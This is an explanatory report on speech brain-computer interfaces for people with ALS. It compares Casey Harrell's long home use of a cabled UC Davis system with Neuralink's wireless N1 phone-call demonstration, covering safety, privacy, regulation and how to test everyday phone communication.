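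From day 600, the team used a transformer, a more accurate type of network that is also the basis of today's large language models. Training one on all his earlier data took 24 to 36 hours on a single graphics card, but the small updates ran in the background while he talked. He could also choose to read up to 20 sentences from the screen in the morning to give the decoder a better start.

The signals lasted well. Throughout the study, more than 90% of the electrodes on each grid could pick up spikes. The researchers compared how strongly each electrode responded to speech on different days, using a measure that gives 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For three of the four grids, the average stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth responded little to speech and was more useful for moving a cursor. This comparison covered speech as a whole, so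 it can't show whether the difference between K and G stayed the same.

Some decoders need no updates for months. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a participant with ALS gave six spoken commands through electrodes on the surface of the brain. The decoder's median accuracy was 90.59% over three months without retraining. Surface electrodes average the activity of thousands of cells, so losing the signal from a few matters less. Choosing among six commands is also far easier than choosing among 125,000 words.

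Neuralink has not described how it updates Shock's decoder. The N1 records from individual cells, as Harrell's electrodes do, and its flexible threads can also move, so the decoder probably needs regular updates. Phone calls would be a poor source of training examples because a user can't keep stopping to rate his sentences. Corrections made with Bloom's new keyboard would be a better source.

### A day with the system

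Harrell and Card describe the daily setup in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, and Harrell wrote his part with the BCI. Each morning his wife starts the computers next to his desk. She cleans the area around the two metal connectors that stick out through the skin of his head, swaps their caps for the recording plugs and connects the plugs to the machine. He then calibrates the system in about five minutes. The whole setup takes about 20 minutes, after which he has used the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch without further help.

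"Independent" in the paper's title means independent of researchers. Harrell still needs a trained carer to connect him to the system in the morning and disconnect him at night. The paper's only explanation for the 33 days on which he didn't use the system is that he may have been travelling or chosen not to use it.

After Harrell finishes a sentence, he looks at buttons to correct it, rate it, have the computer speak it or type it into another program. A privacy mode stops the system from saving anything. At his request, the researchers also added sound effects, so the computer plays a sad trombone when he says "sad trombone".

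He moves the mouse pointer with the same electrodes. At first he tried to move his right hand to do this, but he later said he just moved the pointer by intuition. He used the pointer this way for about two hours a day on average, which is encouraging for Shock, whose implant also records from the speech area. The pointer needed its own calibration, which a new decoder cut from about 17 minutes a day to nine.

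Using speech and a pointer, Harrell could email, text, browse the web and attend video meetings. Card and colleagues reported that he kept a full-time job. Constantin wrote that Harrell had returned to full-time work, but Scientific American had found him still working in 2024, so "returned" is probably wrong. Harrell wrote in 2026 that he was consulting part time after a long career in climate advocacy. He most likely cut his hours after the study's data ended, in about May 2025.

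At home he reads to his daughter, helps her with problems at school and plays Wordle with the family. Before he had the decoder, an assistant could translate only a little of what he wanted to say, and only in a nearly silent room. Now he can join in while his daughter and her friends are making noise. He calls his daily life with the BCI "a little boring" and takes that as a sign that it works.

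The accounts of his home use mention video calls but no ordinary phone calls. A phone call would be slow with his system because the voice plays only after he has finished and the software has rechecked the whole sentence, even though the words reach his screen within about a quarter of a second. With the newer decoder, this check took a median of 1.2 seconds for sentences of fewer than 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones. A listener on the phone would wait nearly 13 seconds for a sentence of average length.

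Some failures had nothing to do with brain signals. The eye tracker needed recalibrating if Harrell or the screen moved, or if the light changed. Software updates and bug fixes made accuracy vary. The computers were also too bulky to take out of the house, so he could not use the BCI at a café or a doctor's surgery. The team did not systematically measure how tiring the system was to use.

### Cables and a cart, or a wireless implant and a phone

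Harrell would most like the system to be portable and wireless, and to turn brain activity into a voice in real time. UC Davis has tried out the real-time voice with him, and Neuralink's hardware is designed to be portable and wireless.

| | Harrell's system | Shock's system |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 256, on four rigid grids | About 1,000, on flexible threads |
| Connection | Two connectors through the skin, with cables | Wireless |
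| Computing | Four computers on a wheeled cart | A phone app, possibly with other computers |
| Daily setup | About 20 minutes, by a trained carer | Recharging; the rest is unpublished |
| Places used | Around the home | The home and, reportedly, a café |
| Published hours of speech use | 3,801 | None |
| Sentences correct at once in daily use | 53.3% | Unpublished |

Shock has used his implant for a phone call without connecting any cables. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) also suggests that the N1 can work through a long day. It describes a medical student called Sebastian who uses his for up to 17 hours a day to study. Sebastian controls a computer with it and doesn't use it for speech, but both tasks need the implant's battery and radio to keep working.

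More electrodes should improve accuracy, but nobody has shown this for Shock. Harrell's cables carry 30,000 samples a second from each electrode, about 7.7 million a second in total, and his decoder uses both the number of spikes and the strength of the signal around them. The N1's radio has to leave out much of that detail, which may offset some of the benefit of its extra electrodes.

Running the language model on a phone may also be difficult. Harrell's newer decoder typically took 1.8 seconds to finish a sentence, and language models accounted for about 1.6 seconds of that. Finding the phonemes took less than a tenth of a second. One of the four computers was used only for the language models. Card and colleagues wrote that the cart holds more computing power than a finished product would need, so a phone may well be able to run a smaller language model, though it might make more mistakes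 with unusual sentences.

Another likely advantage is less work for carers. A user who can't move his hands still needs help charging the implant and the phone. That should take much less than 20 minutes of someone's attention, but Neuralink hasn't published an account of an ordinary day with Bloom.

### Other implants at home

The closest rival is Connexus, a wireless implant from Paradromics. In September, the Michigan woman used it to phone her grandchildren during a study session. On 26 October, three days before Neuralink described Shock's call, Paradromics announced that she was now using it to communicate independently, send text messages and make phone calls. That sounds like regular use, but the company did not say where she does this, how often, or how many words the decoder gets right.

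Two changes should make home use of Connexus easier. In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed participants to connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*). In October, it also dropped a rule that participants must live within four hours' drive of a trial hospital. David Brandman, a leader of the UC Davis home study, is also the Connexus trial's lead investigator, so the trial's staff know what Harrell's carers had to learn.

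Constantin called Harrell's case the longest sustained demonstration of a BCI as a practical daily communication tool outside a laboratory. That may be right for speech, but a woman with ALS in the Netherlands used a simpler implant at home for seven years. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) reported that she used it more as she lost control of her eye tracker. The implant let her click through menus and call a carer, but communicating this way is much slower than speaking.

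She began using the implant less six years after the operation and stopped when her control of it became unreliable. The researchers found no technical fault. Her brain signals had weakened, and Scientific American attributed the loss of control to brain tissue loss from her disease. Harrell's 22 months of good results don't rule out the same decline in him or in Shock.

### What the October visit added

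Harrell had already shown that a person with ALS can hold conversations at home through a speech BCI for months without researchers. Neuralink's visit showed a man doing this through a wireless implant and making an ordinary phone call, with the generated voice sent directly into the call. The café trip, if 凤凰网 described it accurately, took a speech BCI somewhere Harrell's cart can't go.

The visit provided almost no evidence about independence or reliability, because the engineers were in the house rewriting the software. It resembled Harrell's first 280 days, when he needed a member of the research team with him. Shock had been implanted eight or nine months earlier, and Harrell's carers took over from the research team at about nine months. Neuralink has not said whether Shock can start the system without the company's help, how many hours a week he uses it, or whether he kept making calls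 after the engineers left.

The VOICE trial should eventually provide better evidence. It aims to enroll six participants and is due to end in October 2031, according to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah. 凤凰网 reports that its main measure is harm from the device or the surgery in the first 12 months, and its second is speech performance. Shock will reach the 12-month mark in January 2027.

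## Keeping the system safe and working at home

After Neuralink's engineers left, Shock had a battery-powered implant in his skull and an experimental app on his phone, and his ALS was still getting worse. He may need the system for years after the VOICE trial's main safety measure ends at 12 months.

### The operation

To implant an N1, a surgeon cuts a round piece out of the skull and a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first recipient in January 2024, as Vance recounted in *The Merge*. The operation can cause bleeding, a stroke, a seizure or an infection, and surgeons usually have to remove an infected implant. ALS weakens the breathing muscles, which makes a general anaesthetic more dangerous.

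Neuralink screens out many of the people most likely to have complications. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *VOICE*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, excludes anyone at moderate or high risk of serious problems around the time of the operation, as well as people with poorly controlled diabetes or seizures. Participants must also be expected to live at least another year. These rules are sensible, but they will probably make the trial's safety record look better than it would among everyone with ALS who might want the implant.

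In January 2026 Neuralink reported zero serious device-related adverse events, according to a Reuters report carried by Radio USA. "Serious" normally means that an event killed or endangered the person, did lasting damage or required hospital treatment. "Device-related" can exclude harm that investigators blame on the operation. The count remained zero even though Arbaugh's implant lost most of its signals in 2024.

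The number of recipients is also small. The Debrief counted 21 early in the year. Even if each person had a 13% risk of a serious event, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 21 had one, so a clean record can't rule out a risk that high. Neuralink now counts more than 30 participants. If none of them has had a serious event, the highest risk that can't be ruled out falls to just under 10%.

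Neuralink's rival Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its implant through the blood vessels. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reported that six users went a year without a serious event linked to the device in the brain or blood vessels. A group that small could have no such events even if the risk were nearly 40%.

Combining the results of different trials would help, but *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) explained that this is difficult because some people appear in more than one study, studies measure the time at risk differently, and long-term follow-up has gaps. The paper also counted the loss of a function that a participant has come to depend on as part of the safety record. By that standard, an implant that stops producing speech can harm its user even if it doesn't damage the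 brain.

### Charging, and the threads that pulled back

The N1 charges wirelessly through the skin, and its battery, like any rechargeable one, loses capacity with age. If a battery lasts 17 hours when new, it will last less than 14 after losing a fifth of its capacity, and the user will need to recharge before bedtime. Replacing a worn-out battery would take another operation.

Neuralink employees told Reuters that the lithium battery was one of the FDA's main concerns when it rejected the company's first application for human trials in 2022, according to Virgin Radio Dubai. They said the agency had also asked whether the implant's threads might move within the brain and whether surgeons could remove the implant without damaging tissue. The FDA allowed the first human trial in May 2023, after Neuralink had addressed its concerns.

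Arbaugh's threads did move, but outwards. Each thread runs from the implant, which is fixed in the skull, into the brain. If the brain shifts away from the skull, the threads can slide out of it. Arbaugh lost the signal from 80–85% of his electrodes in the weeks after his operation, according to figures in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*.

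Neuralink did not operate again. The Star's *Neuralink says second brain device implant 'went well'* (2024) reported that software changes had reduced the problem. Neuralink said at the time that it had made the recording more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of cells and improved how the decoder turned that activity into cursor movements. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported that the threads had stabilised and that Arbaugh's performance had recovered to more than double the previous world record for cursor control with a BCI.

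When operating on the second recipient, Alex, the surgeons reduced the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. Neuralink reported no thread retraction afterward, but Musk estimated that only about 400 of Alex's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. Both can be true because a thread can stay in place without having an active cell near each electrode. Alex still had at least twice as many working electrodes as Arbaugh, so Popular Science understated the improvement when it put it at around 10%.

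*Musk's Neuralink says second trial implant went well, no thread retraction issue* (Reuters, 2024) cites an earlier Reuters report that Neuralink knew about thread retraction from animal trials. Critics can fairly ask why the first recipient had to discover the problem. Neuralink says its growing trials are meant to improve both the hardware and the procedure.

Arbaugh's recovery may not carry over to speech. Controlling a cursor takes a direction, a speed and a click, while a speech decoder has to distinguish about forty phonemes. Arbaugh had roughly 150 to 200 working electrodes left, fewer than Harrell's 256. A speech user who lost as many might still talk, but probably with more errors. Neuralink could help by publishing the number of working electrodes for each VOICE participant every few months.

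The implant may also complicate other medical care. VOICE excludes people who need magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for an ongoing condition, which suggests that Neuralink doesn't want participants to have these scans routinely. A participant who later has back pain or a suspected tumour may have to settle for another kind of scan, so their regular doctors need to know about the implant.

### When ALS reaches the signals

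Retraining can usually fix day-to-day drift. ALS could cause a worse problem by killing the cells that produce the signals. The longest test of whether this happens is the Dutch case that Vansteensel and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The woman, who was diagnosed in 2008, was on a ventilator and almost completely paralysed when surgeons in Utrecht placed electrode strips on the surface of her brain in October 2015. She produced clicks by trying to move her right hand. At first she used the implant mainly outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. From September 2020 a night mode let her call a carer for medicine or to have her airway cleared. For the next 11 months she used the system for 20 to 24 hours a day.

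When her control began to fail after about six years, carers could no longer tell whether a call was intentional. She had usually answered their questions by moving the corner of her mouth, but she was losing that movement too. She stopped using the system at night in October 2022 and altogether by March 2023, and within months she lost her last voluntary movement.

The electrodes' response when she tried to move her right hand had almost disappeared, but a test suggested that they still worked. When researchers stroked the hand with a brush, the same electrodes still recorded a clear response. A broken electrode or wire should have weakened both responses.

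Brain scans showed severe shrinkage between 2015 and 2023. Brain tissue filled 82% of the measured space in the right frontal lobe in the first scan but only 58% in the second, with fluid filling the rest. Across the whole right half of the brain, the share of tissue fell by 13 percentage points, compared with about three in healthy ageing. The surgeons had attached the strips to the skull, so the brain had probably shrunk away from the strips.

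Vansteensel and colleagues could not settle on one cause. The growing distance between her brain and the electrodes would explain why the signals gradually weakened. The cells for hand movement may also have died, or she may have found it harder to concentrate on the attempts. Electrodes inside the brain might reduce the distance, and a simpler task might help a tired or distracted user. If the cells died, though, no decoder could recover the commands they used to send.

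Brain shrinkage could also cause a problem specific to electrodes inside the brain. The N1's threads hang from an implant in the skull, so a shrinking brain might slowly pull away from them, much as Arbaugh's brain pulled away within weeks. No one has reported this in a Neuralink participant with ALS. Bradford Smith would be worth checking because he has had his implant longer than Shock.

Newer studies are encouraging but short. Harrell's signals held up for 22 months. In *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, which tested implants in a blood vessel, three people with ALS had stable signals for a year and two for six months. The researchers still listed the effect of ALS on the motor cortex as an open question.

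A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the disease has affected the brain signals. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch-scan spelling*, a participant's performance fell after nearly four months without retraining because several electrodes over the hand area had begun to record weaker responses. A new click detector, trained on less data than the old one, brought performance back to its earlier level.

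The Dutch woman's signals began to decline about 13 years after her diagnosis, but many people with ALS die within five years of their first symptoms, so the signals may well last as long as most users need them. The exceptions are likely to be people who live for many years on a ventilator, who are also the most likely to lose every other way to communicate.

### Repairs, back-ups and the end of support

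Shock's voice on the phone depends on Apple as well as Neuralink. Apple releases a major new version of the iPhone's software every autumn, and a change to its rules for calls or keyboards could break part of Bloom. Only Neuralink can then repair the app. A cautious user would turn off automatic updates, wait until Neuralink had tested the new version, and keep a second phone with a working copy of Bloom. (If Neuralink distributes Bloom through TestFlight, Apple's service for trial apps, each version also expires after 90 days, so someone has to keep issuing new ones.)

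Neuralink's *Restore independence through clinical trials* offers participants a "dedicated team" before, during and after the procedure, and the company covers the cost of the device and care. Neuralink doesn't say there how quickly the team responds or how long it will keep helping after a trial ends. The visit to Shock's home shows that the company can give one participant a lot of attention. Giving thousands of customers the same help right after an iPhone update would be much harder.

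A carer has to handle everyday problems, and VOICE requires each participant to have a stable carer. It would be sensible to train a second person to charge the implant and restart the app in case the carer falls ill.

The back-up for the implant has to change as the disease progresses. After the Dutch woman lost control of her eye tracker, the BCI was her only communication technology for more than three years. Shock might use saved phrases now, a switch later and a letter board with eye movements after that, and he should practise each one before he needs it.

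Users would be worse off if the company failed than if they lost a phone. Second Sight, an American firm, sold an implant called Argus II that gave blind people limited artificial vision. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the implant after financial trouble, leaving more than 350 people with eye implants that nobody could reliably repair or replace. Some could keep using theirs only until a part failed.

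The Dutch researchers faced a milder version of this problem. The woman's transmitter, a Medtronic device in her chest, had a limited battery, and the team expected replacements to become unavailable. In September 2020, while they could still get one, surgeons gave her a new device with a full battery. She needed another operation because of the supply problem, but the new device was still working when she lost the ability to control the BCI.

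A Neuralink user couldn't simply switch to another company's app, because Bloom and its decoder are built around the N1. Neuralink could reduce the danger by setting aside money for repairs and removals and agreeing to release the software if it stops supporting the implant. It has not published such a plan. Participants may withdraw from a trial at any time, but withdrawing would be a serious loss for someone who relies on the implant to speak. Before surgery, participants should ask who will keep the app running after the trial ends and who would pay to remove the implant.

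### Who holds the recordings

If Bloom eventually does all the decoding on the phone, as Neuralink intends, the brain signals could stay in the user's home. But Neuralink's engineers need recordings to improve the decoder, so at least some of Shock's data presumably reaches the company's computers. His generated voice travels through the phone network like any other caller's. Grok normally runs on remote servers, so a request to it probably leaves the phone as text.

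Neuralink's most specific public promises about data don't cover brain signals. On its registry page for people in Britain who might join a future trial, Neuralink promises not to sell the personal information they provide and to delete it within a month if they withdraw. Anyone who joins a trial signs a separate consent document. Synchron's *Privacy Policy* similarly leaves trial data to the trial's protocol and consent forms.

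US law also leaves most of the decisions to those consent forms. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant 'pioneers' fight*, apparently from September 2025, reported that four states had passed laws to protect consumers' neural data. Such laws don't apply to clinical trials. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects certain information in medical records but not all neural data from research. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research, leaves data sharing and storage largely to ethics boards and consent forms. Neuralink pays for VOICE itself, but FDA rules still require informed consent and ethics board approval.

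The state laws would matter more if Neuralink began selling the implant. According to slides by the law firm Cooley, California's law covers information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", but not information inferred from other sources. That clearly includes the spikes an N1 records, but it is less certain that it includes the sentences Bloom makes from them.

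California also lets consumers opt out of some uses of their data instead of requiring companies to ask first. That right applies only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics about the person, so a company that used recordings only to improve its decoder might argue that customers couldn't opt out. The MIND Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect neural data.

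Some people with implants want much more control. J. Galen Buckwalter, who has 384 electrodes in his brain for a Caltech study, told The Record that he can't access his own recordings. He made a song from the firing of his neurons, but he needed one of the researchers to help. Buckwalter and other participants, who call themselves the BCI Pioneers Coalition, are drafting an addition to consent forms that would explain the privacy risks and give people access to their data. Caltech said it was evaluating their concerns.

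Their strongest argument is that researchers might one day extract stray thoughts from data collected now, as Margot Hanley of Duke University warned. Today's decoders get mostly gibberish from unprompted thinking, but researchers could run a better one on the same files. A speech BCI can't work without recording, but the company doesn't have to keep everything. Harrell can stop his system from saving data. A similar control in Bloom would help, as would a set date for deleting raw signals.

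### What the FDA has allowed

The N1 is an investigational device, so Neuralink may implant it only in approved studies and may not sell it. According to Quartz, early feasibility studies such as VOICE help a company develop its product and provide initial safety data. Neuralink's earlier feasibility study was to track adverse events for up to 72 months. A pivotal trial follows the feasibility stage and collects the main evidence for approval.

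The FDA has also given Neuralink a breakthrough device designation for restoring speech, according to Digger Insights' *Neuralink Just Gave a Man His Voice Back*. The designation is for devices that might treat a life-threatening or irreversibly disabling condition more effectively than existing options. Neuralink gets more advice from FDA staff and an earlier place in the queue for review, but it still has to show that the device is safe and effective.

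| Step | What it permits | Speech with the N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early feasibility study | Implants in a few people | VOICE, six planned |
| Breakthrough designation | Closer contact with the FDA and priority review | Granted |
| Pivotal trial | Implants in a larger study to support an application | None announced |
| Marketing approval | Sale for the approved use | None |

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which it called the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and that success would not automatically lead to approval.

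LINK appears to test control of computers and other devices, not speech. Its safety results should still help a later application for speech, since the implant is the same. But Neuralink would probably need another pivotal trial to show that the decoder lets people communicate. The company took 34 months from Arbaugh's operation to get permission for LINK. At the same pace from VOICE's start in October 2025, it would get permission for a pivotal speech trial in about August 2028. The breakthrough designation might shorten the wait.

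Outsiders may have to wait longer for the VOICE results. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists completion in October 2028 and a deadline for reporting results a year later. The October 2031 date in the other copy of the registry entry is probably the end of longer follow-up. Even the 2029 deadline may not be binding, because early feasibility studies are exempt from the usual rules on public registration, according to Quartz.

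The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of Neuralink, complained on 1 December that the company had reached the pivotal stage without publishing a promised peer-reviewed paper on its human results. It also pointed to the February 2025 dismissal of about 20 people from the FDA office that reviews Neuralink, during cuts led by Musk's government efficiency team. Reuters reported later that month that the agency had asked some of them to return. The cuts make the missing paper matter more because independent researchers can't check the safety data themselves, though the cuts don't prove that the FDA went easy on Neuralink.

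The FDA can also stop a trial. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the rival company Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief that regulators could put a company on hold after a serious event, and recalled that the FDA had halted sales of pacemakers because of problems with their leads. A serious fault in a LINK participant's N1 could therefore delay new speech implants too, even if Shock's was working properly.

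## How to judge whether everyday communication has been restored

Neuralink's strongest published speech result, from 28 October 2026, is 75 words a minute in the first week, with a 5.8% word error rate on a 125,000-word vocabulary. It comes from one unnamed participant with ALS. The participant could be Shock, but Terry also has ALS, and the trial may have added others since.

Two weak clues suggest the figure isn't Shock's. His first week of use was in early 2026, so if it were his, Neuralink would have held it back for about nine months. He was also probably still saying words aloud that week, and people with damaged speech tend to do that slowly, as Harrell did.

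### Seventy-five words a minute

Reports disagree about which week this was. 凤凰网 wrote that it was the first week of use, and 江流川 that it was the first week after implantation. The first week of use is more likely, since patients need time to heal (Harrell's published data start 25 days after his operation). Either way, the result is early. Later results could be better, because the participant had little practice and the decoder had little data, or worse, because the electrodes were still new. Arbaugh lost most of his signals within weeks of surgery, and Neuralink hasn't said how this participant did in the second month.

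Nobody outside the company knows what the task was. 江流川 pointed out that 75 words a minute could be a top speed or an average. Someone who copied nine ten-word sentences at 50 words a minute and a tenth sentence at 75 would have "reached" 75 with an average of 52. The speed and the error rate may not come from the same sentences. No published account connects either figure with phone calls.

Speed also depends on the person. A speech BCI can't produce words faster than its user attempts them, and VOICE accepts people with severe speech impairment as well as people with no speech at all. Somebody whose tongue still moves fairly well might reach 75 words a minute with the same implant that gives another participant 40.

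Seventy-five words a minute is a good speed but not a record. A UCSF team reached 78 in 2023, as 江流川 noted. Neuralink's earlier participants had typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company wants VOICE to reach 140, according to Tesla North. The low error rate is more impressive than the speed because it came so early and with such a large vocabulary.

Nader Pouratian, the Dallas neurosurgeon who leads the trial, presented data from it at the 2026 annual meeting of NEALS, a consortium of ALS research centres. 凤凰网 gives no further detail, so he may have discussed this participant, several participants, or mostly safety. ALS specialists at a meeting can ask harder questions than readers of a social media post, but a talk doesn't give other researchers a full description of the methods to check.

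### What VOICE can establish

VOICE (NCT07224256) began in October 2025, with a planned enrollment of six people at one hospital, UT Southwestern in Dallas. Participants must be 22 to 75 years old, with severely impaired speech and impaired use of the arms or hands. The cause can be ALS, a stroke, a spinal cord injury or primary lateral sclerosis, which is related to ALS but progresses more slowly. Participants must also be able to communicate in English, which probably excludes anyone who has lost every means of communication.

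The trial's main outcomes, measured at 12 months, are the proportion of participants with an adverse event related to the device and the proportion with one related to the procedure. Both include non-serious events, so the results should be more informative than the company's count of zero serious events. But with only six participants, each person affected changes the proportion by 17 percentage points.

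Speech falls under the secondary outcomes, as "preliminary efficacy of the N1 Implant" over up to 48 months. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry gives no unit or target for this. Researchers register outcomes in advance largely to prevent selective reporting, but without a unit or target, Neuralink could still wait for the results and emphasise whichever looked best of words per minute, word errors or hours of use.

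The entry lists October 2028 for the last visit for the main outcomes and October 2031 for the last visit overall. These dates are 12 and 48 months after October 2027, so Neuralink apparently plans to operate on its last participant by about then. FDAAA TrialsTracker classes VOICE as a trial that must report its results, so the 2029 deadline may be binding after all. Neuralink does not intend to share individual participants' data, so outsiders will probably have to work from summaries.

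The trial has no control group, and everyone involved knows who has the implant. These weaknesses would be serious in a drug trial but matter less here, because speech lost to ALS doesn't return on its own, and hoping the implant works won't make its decoder pick the right words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Six people are enough to show that the implant lets some people communicate and to reveal common harms.

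The trial has too few participants to show what share of people with ALS would benefit. Its registered outcomes also include no comparison with the aids participants already had, so VOICE may never show whether the implant was worth an operation. Ratings of effort and satisfaction need particular care because participants who have had brain surgery and become fond of the engineers may well rate the implant generously.

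### A test for phone calls

A reasonable test would last six months and include about 200 calls. The user would phone from home with only his usual carer to help, and no engineer in the house or connected remotely. Neuralink could keep updating Bloom as long as it recorded which version he used for each call. The phone's call list would provide the total, so that failed calls couldn't be left out.

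The participant would toss a coin before each call to decide whether to use the implant or his previous method, so that each is used for about half the calls. For a fair comparison, most people's previous method would need to be typing with saved phrases ready to play, set up by someone who knows how.

The people he calls should be strangers. Paradromics describes its first participant as a woman whose husband can often understand her remaining speech, but who now finds it far harder to communicate with others. If a couple like that has a good phone call, the husband's ability to understand her may have helped as much as the implant. Even strangers get better at following an unusual voice, so each should take only one or two calls.

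To score the calls, the researchers could give him a card of facts to convey in his own words, for example that he wants to move Thursday's dental appointment to the 14th, after three o'clock, and that his number ends in 0482. The listener would write down what she understood, and a scorer who doesn't know which method he used would compare her notes with the card.

Suppose he completes 80 of 100 calls with the implant and 65 of 100 with the old method. The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 12 points, which is just small enough to conclude that the implant helped him. With 20 calls by each method, the margin would be about 27 points, and the same difference could easily be luck.

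| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Calls completed | Share of all attempted calls in which every fact in the listener's notes is right |
| Words understood | Listeners write out a few sentences, and the user says what he meant |
| Latency | Time from the end of a question to the first word of the answer, with the slowest tenth reported separately |
| Repairs | Number of times per call that either person repeats or corrects something |
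| Hours used | Hours per week, including weeks with none |
| Effort | A score from 0 to 10 after each call, plus calls he cut short because he was tired |
| User's own rating | Whether he would choose the same method for that call again |

Somebody has to settle the definitions, such as what counts as a wrong word, before the first call. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for Card and colleagues' study of Harrell, one anonymous reviewer asked whether a plural in place of a singular counted as an error, how much Harrell depended on eye gaze, and what he and his carers thought of the system. Another asked whether the team had tried to measure accuracy from Harrell's own ratings.

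Repairs are easy to undercount. Harrell corrected 23,566 sentences on his screen, changing 31,557 words, or about 1.3 per sentence, according to Card and colleagues. That takes little effort for someone with a screen and time to use it, but on the phone a correction may mean interrupting, explaining and checking that the other person has understood.

Effort belongs on the list because people will give up accuracy to reduce effort, as Harrell did when he switched to silent speech. If the researchers had scored only accuracy, his preferred way of speaking would have looked worse.

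### How a good decoder can lose the call

The results in this example are invented. A user's decoder gets 97% of words right when he copies sentences from a screen, and it does just as well on the phone. He attempts 100 calls to strangers and businesses:

| What goes wrong | Calls lost | Calls left |
|---|---|---|
| The voice never starts | 8 | 92 |
| The listener hangs up during the first silence | 22 | 70 |
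| An automated menu times out | 9 | 61 |
| The listener writes down a wrong name, date or number | 13 | 48 |
| The user is too tired to finish | 4 | 44 |

He completes 44 of 100 calls, but the 97% accuracy figure is still correct because it covers only the words that reached the decoder. In 39 of the 56 failed calls, the voice never started or came too late. Another 13 failed because a detail was wrong. Those errors do count in the accuracy figure, but a ten-minute call can contain hundreds of correct words and still fail because of one wrong digit.

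Suppose his old method, typing with saved phrases, completes 50 calls. It takes three times as long as the implant, but the opening phrase plays at once and fewer people hang up. On this evidence, the implant would be a poor way to get a prescription refilled. Since his sister doesn't hang up, he might still prefer the implant for talking to her.

The breakdown also helps engineers decide what to fix. If a recorded greeting cut the early hang-ups from 22 to 6, another 16 calls would get past the first silence. If they succeeded at the same rate as the other calls that got that far, about ten would be completed, for a total of 54. Raising the decoder's accuracy to 99% might prevent two-thirds of the wrong details and bring the total to about 52, so in this example the greeting would help slightly more. Neuralink's engineers built such a greeting in October, and it would be useful to know how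 many strangers stay on the line with and without it.

### The October visit, line by line

In the table below, "shown" marks claims that must be true for the call to have happened, though the evidence that it happened comes from Neuralink. "Company only" marks claims supported only by Neuralink's statements, including press accounts of its material.

| Part of the test | The October visit | Verdict |
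|---|---|---|
| A generated voice carries a two-way iPhone call | Shock and his wife had a conversation | Shown |
| Unassisted use over months | Engineers were in the house, and Neuralink has published nothing about later calls | Unknown |
| Calls to people who don't know the user | His wife took the call; the reported café order was face to face | Unknown |
| Comparison with his existing aid | None published | Unknown |
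| Share of calls completed | One success, from an unpublished number of attempts | Unknown |
| Words understood | The couple reportedly joked with each other; no listening test | Company only |
| Latency | No figure for the call | Unknown |
| Repairs | A new tool for correcting text, but no count from the call | Unknown |
| Hours used | None published | Unknown |
| Effort | No score, though losing the button presses should help | Unknown |
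| User's own rating | The couple gave the engineers feedback; no score | Company only |

Three days is too short to measure months of use, and the engineers had come to build prototypes, so most of the unknowns are not failures. But a few of the gaps would be easy to fill. An uncut recording of the call would let readers measure the latency and count the repairs. One call to a shop, made with the shop's consent, would be better evidence of how well the system works with strangers than another ten calls home.

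### What an early call is worth

Shock and his wife got to know each other over the phone, and ALS had made that kind of conversation difficult or impossible. If they laughed and teased each other again, the call was worth having, whatever its error rate. A test with strangers could easily miss this. The implant is supposed to improve the user's life, and he may care more about joking with one particular person than about being able to phone a hundred businesses.

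An early demonstration is also useful because one success is enough to show that something is possible, and the first attempt at a real task reveals problems that a laboratory task doesn't have, such as what to say to a stranger while the decoder is working. People with ALS have little time to wait for VOICE to report in 2029. 江流川 is sceptical about much of the publicity but credited Neuralink with developing the electrodes, surgical robot, wireless link and decoder together, which should make the system easier to standardise. A call on an ordinary iPhone is a reasonable early sign of that advantage.

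A demonstration may not represent a typical day, though people can mistake it for one. Neuralink chooses what to publish, and a successful call looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fifteenth. Videos of successful calls also reach far more people than a table of failed calls would. The company's September video of a man speaking to his partner drew millions of views, according to זרחין.

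This could harm patients. A family that believes ALS no longer stops people from making phone calls might put off recording the patient's voice, which is easy soon after diagnosis but may be impossible a year later. Another patient might agree to brain surgery expecting to call the pharmacy without help, though nobody has published evidence that a Neuralink user can do this.

Even after a good result at six months, the test would need repeating. The Dutch woman whom Vansteensel and colleagues followed used her implant for years before her signals faded, so a user who passed should probably take a shorter version every year.

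For now, there is a stronger case that the call was valuable than that everyday communication has been restored. Neuralink could start to provide the missing evidence without waiting for a formal trial. Shock's iPhone presumably already lists the calls he has made since the engineers left and how long each one lasted. With his permission, the company could publish how many he attempted, how many he made alone and how many ended within the first fifteen seconds.
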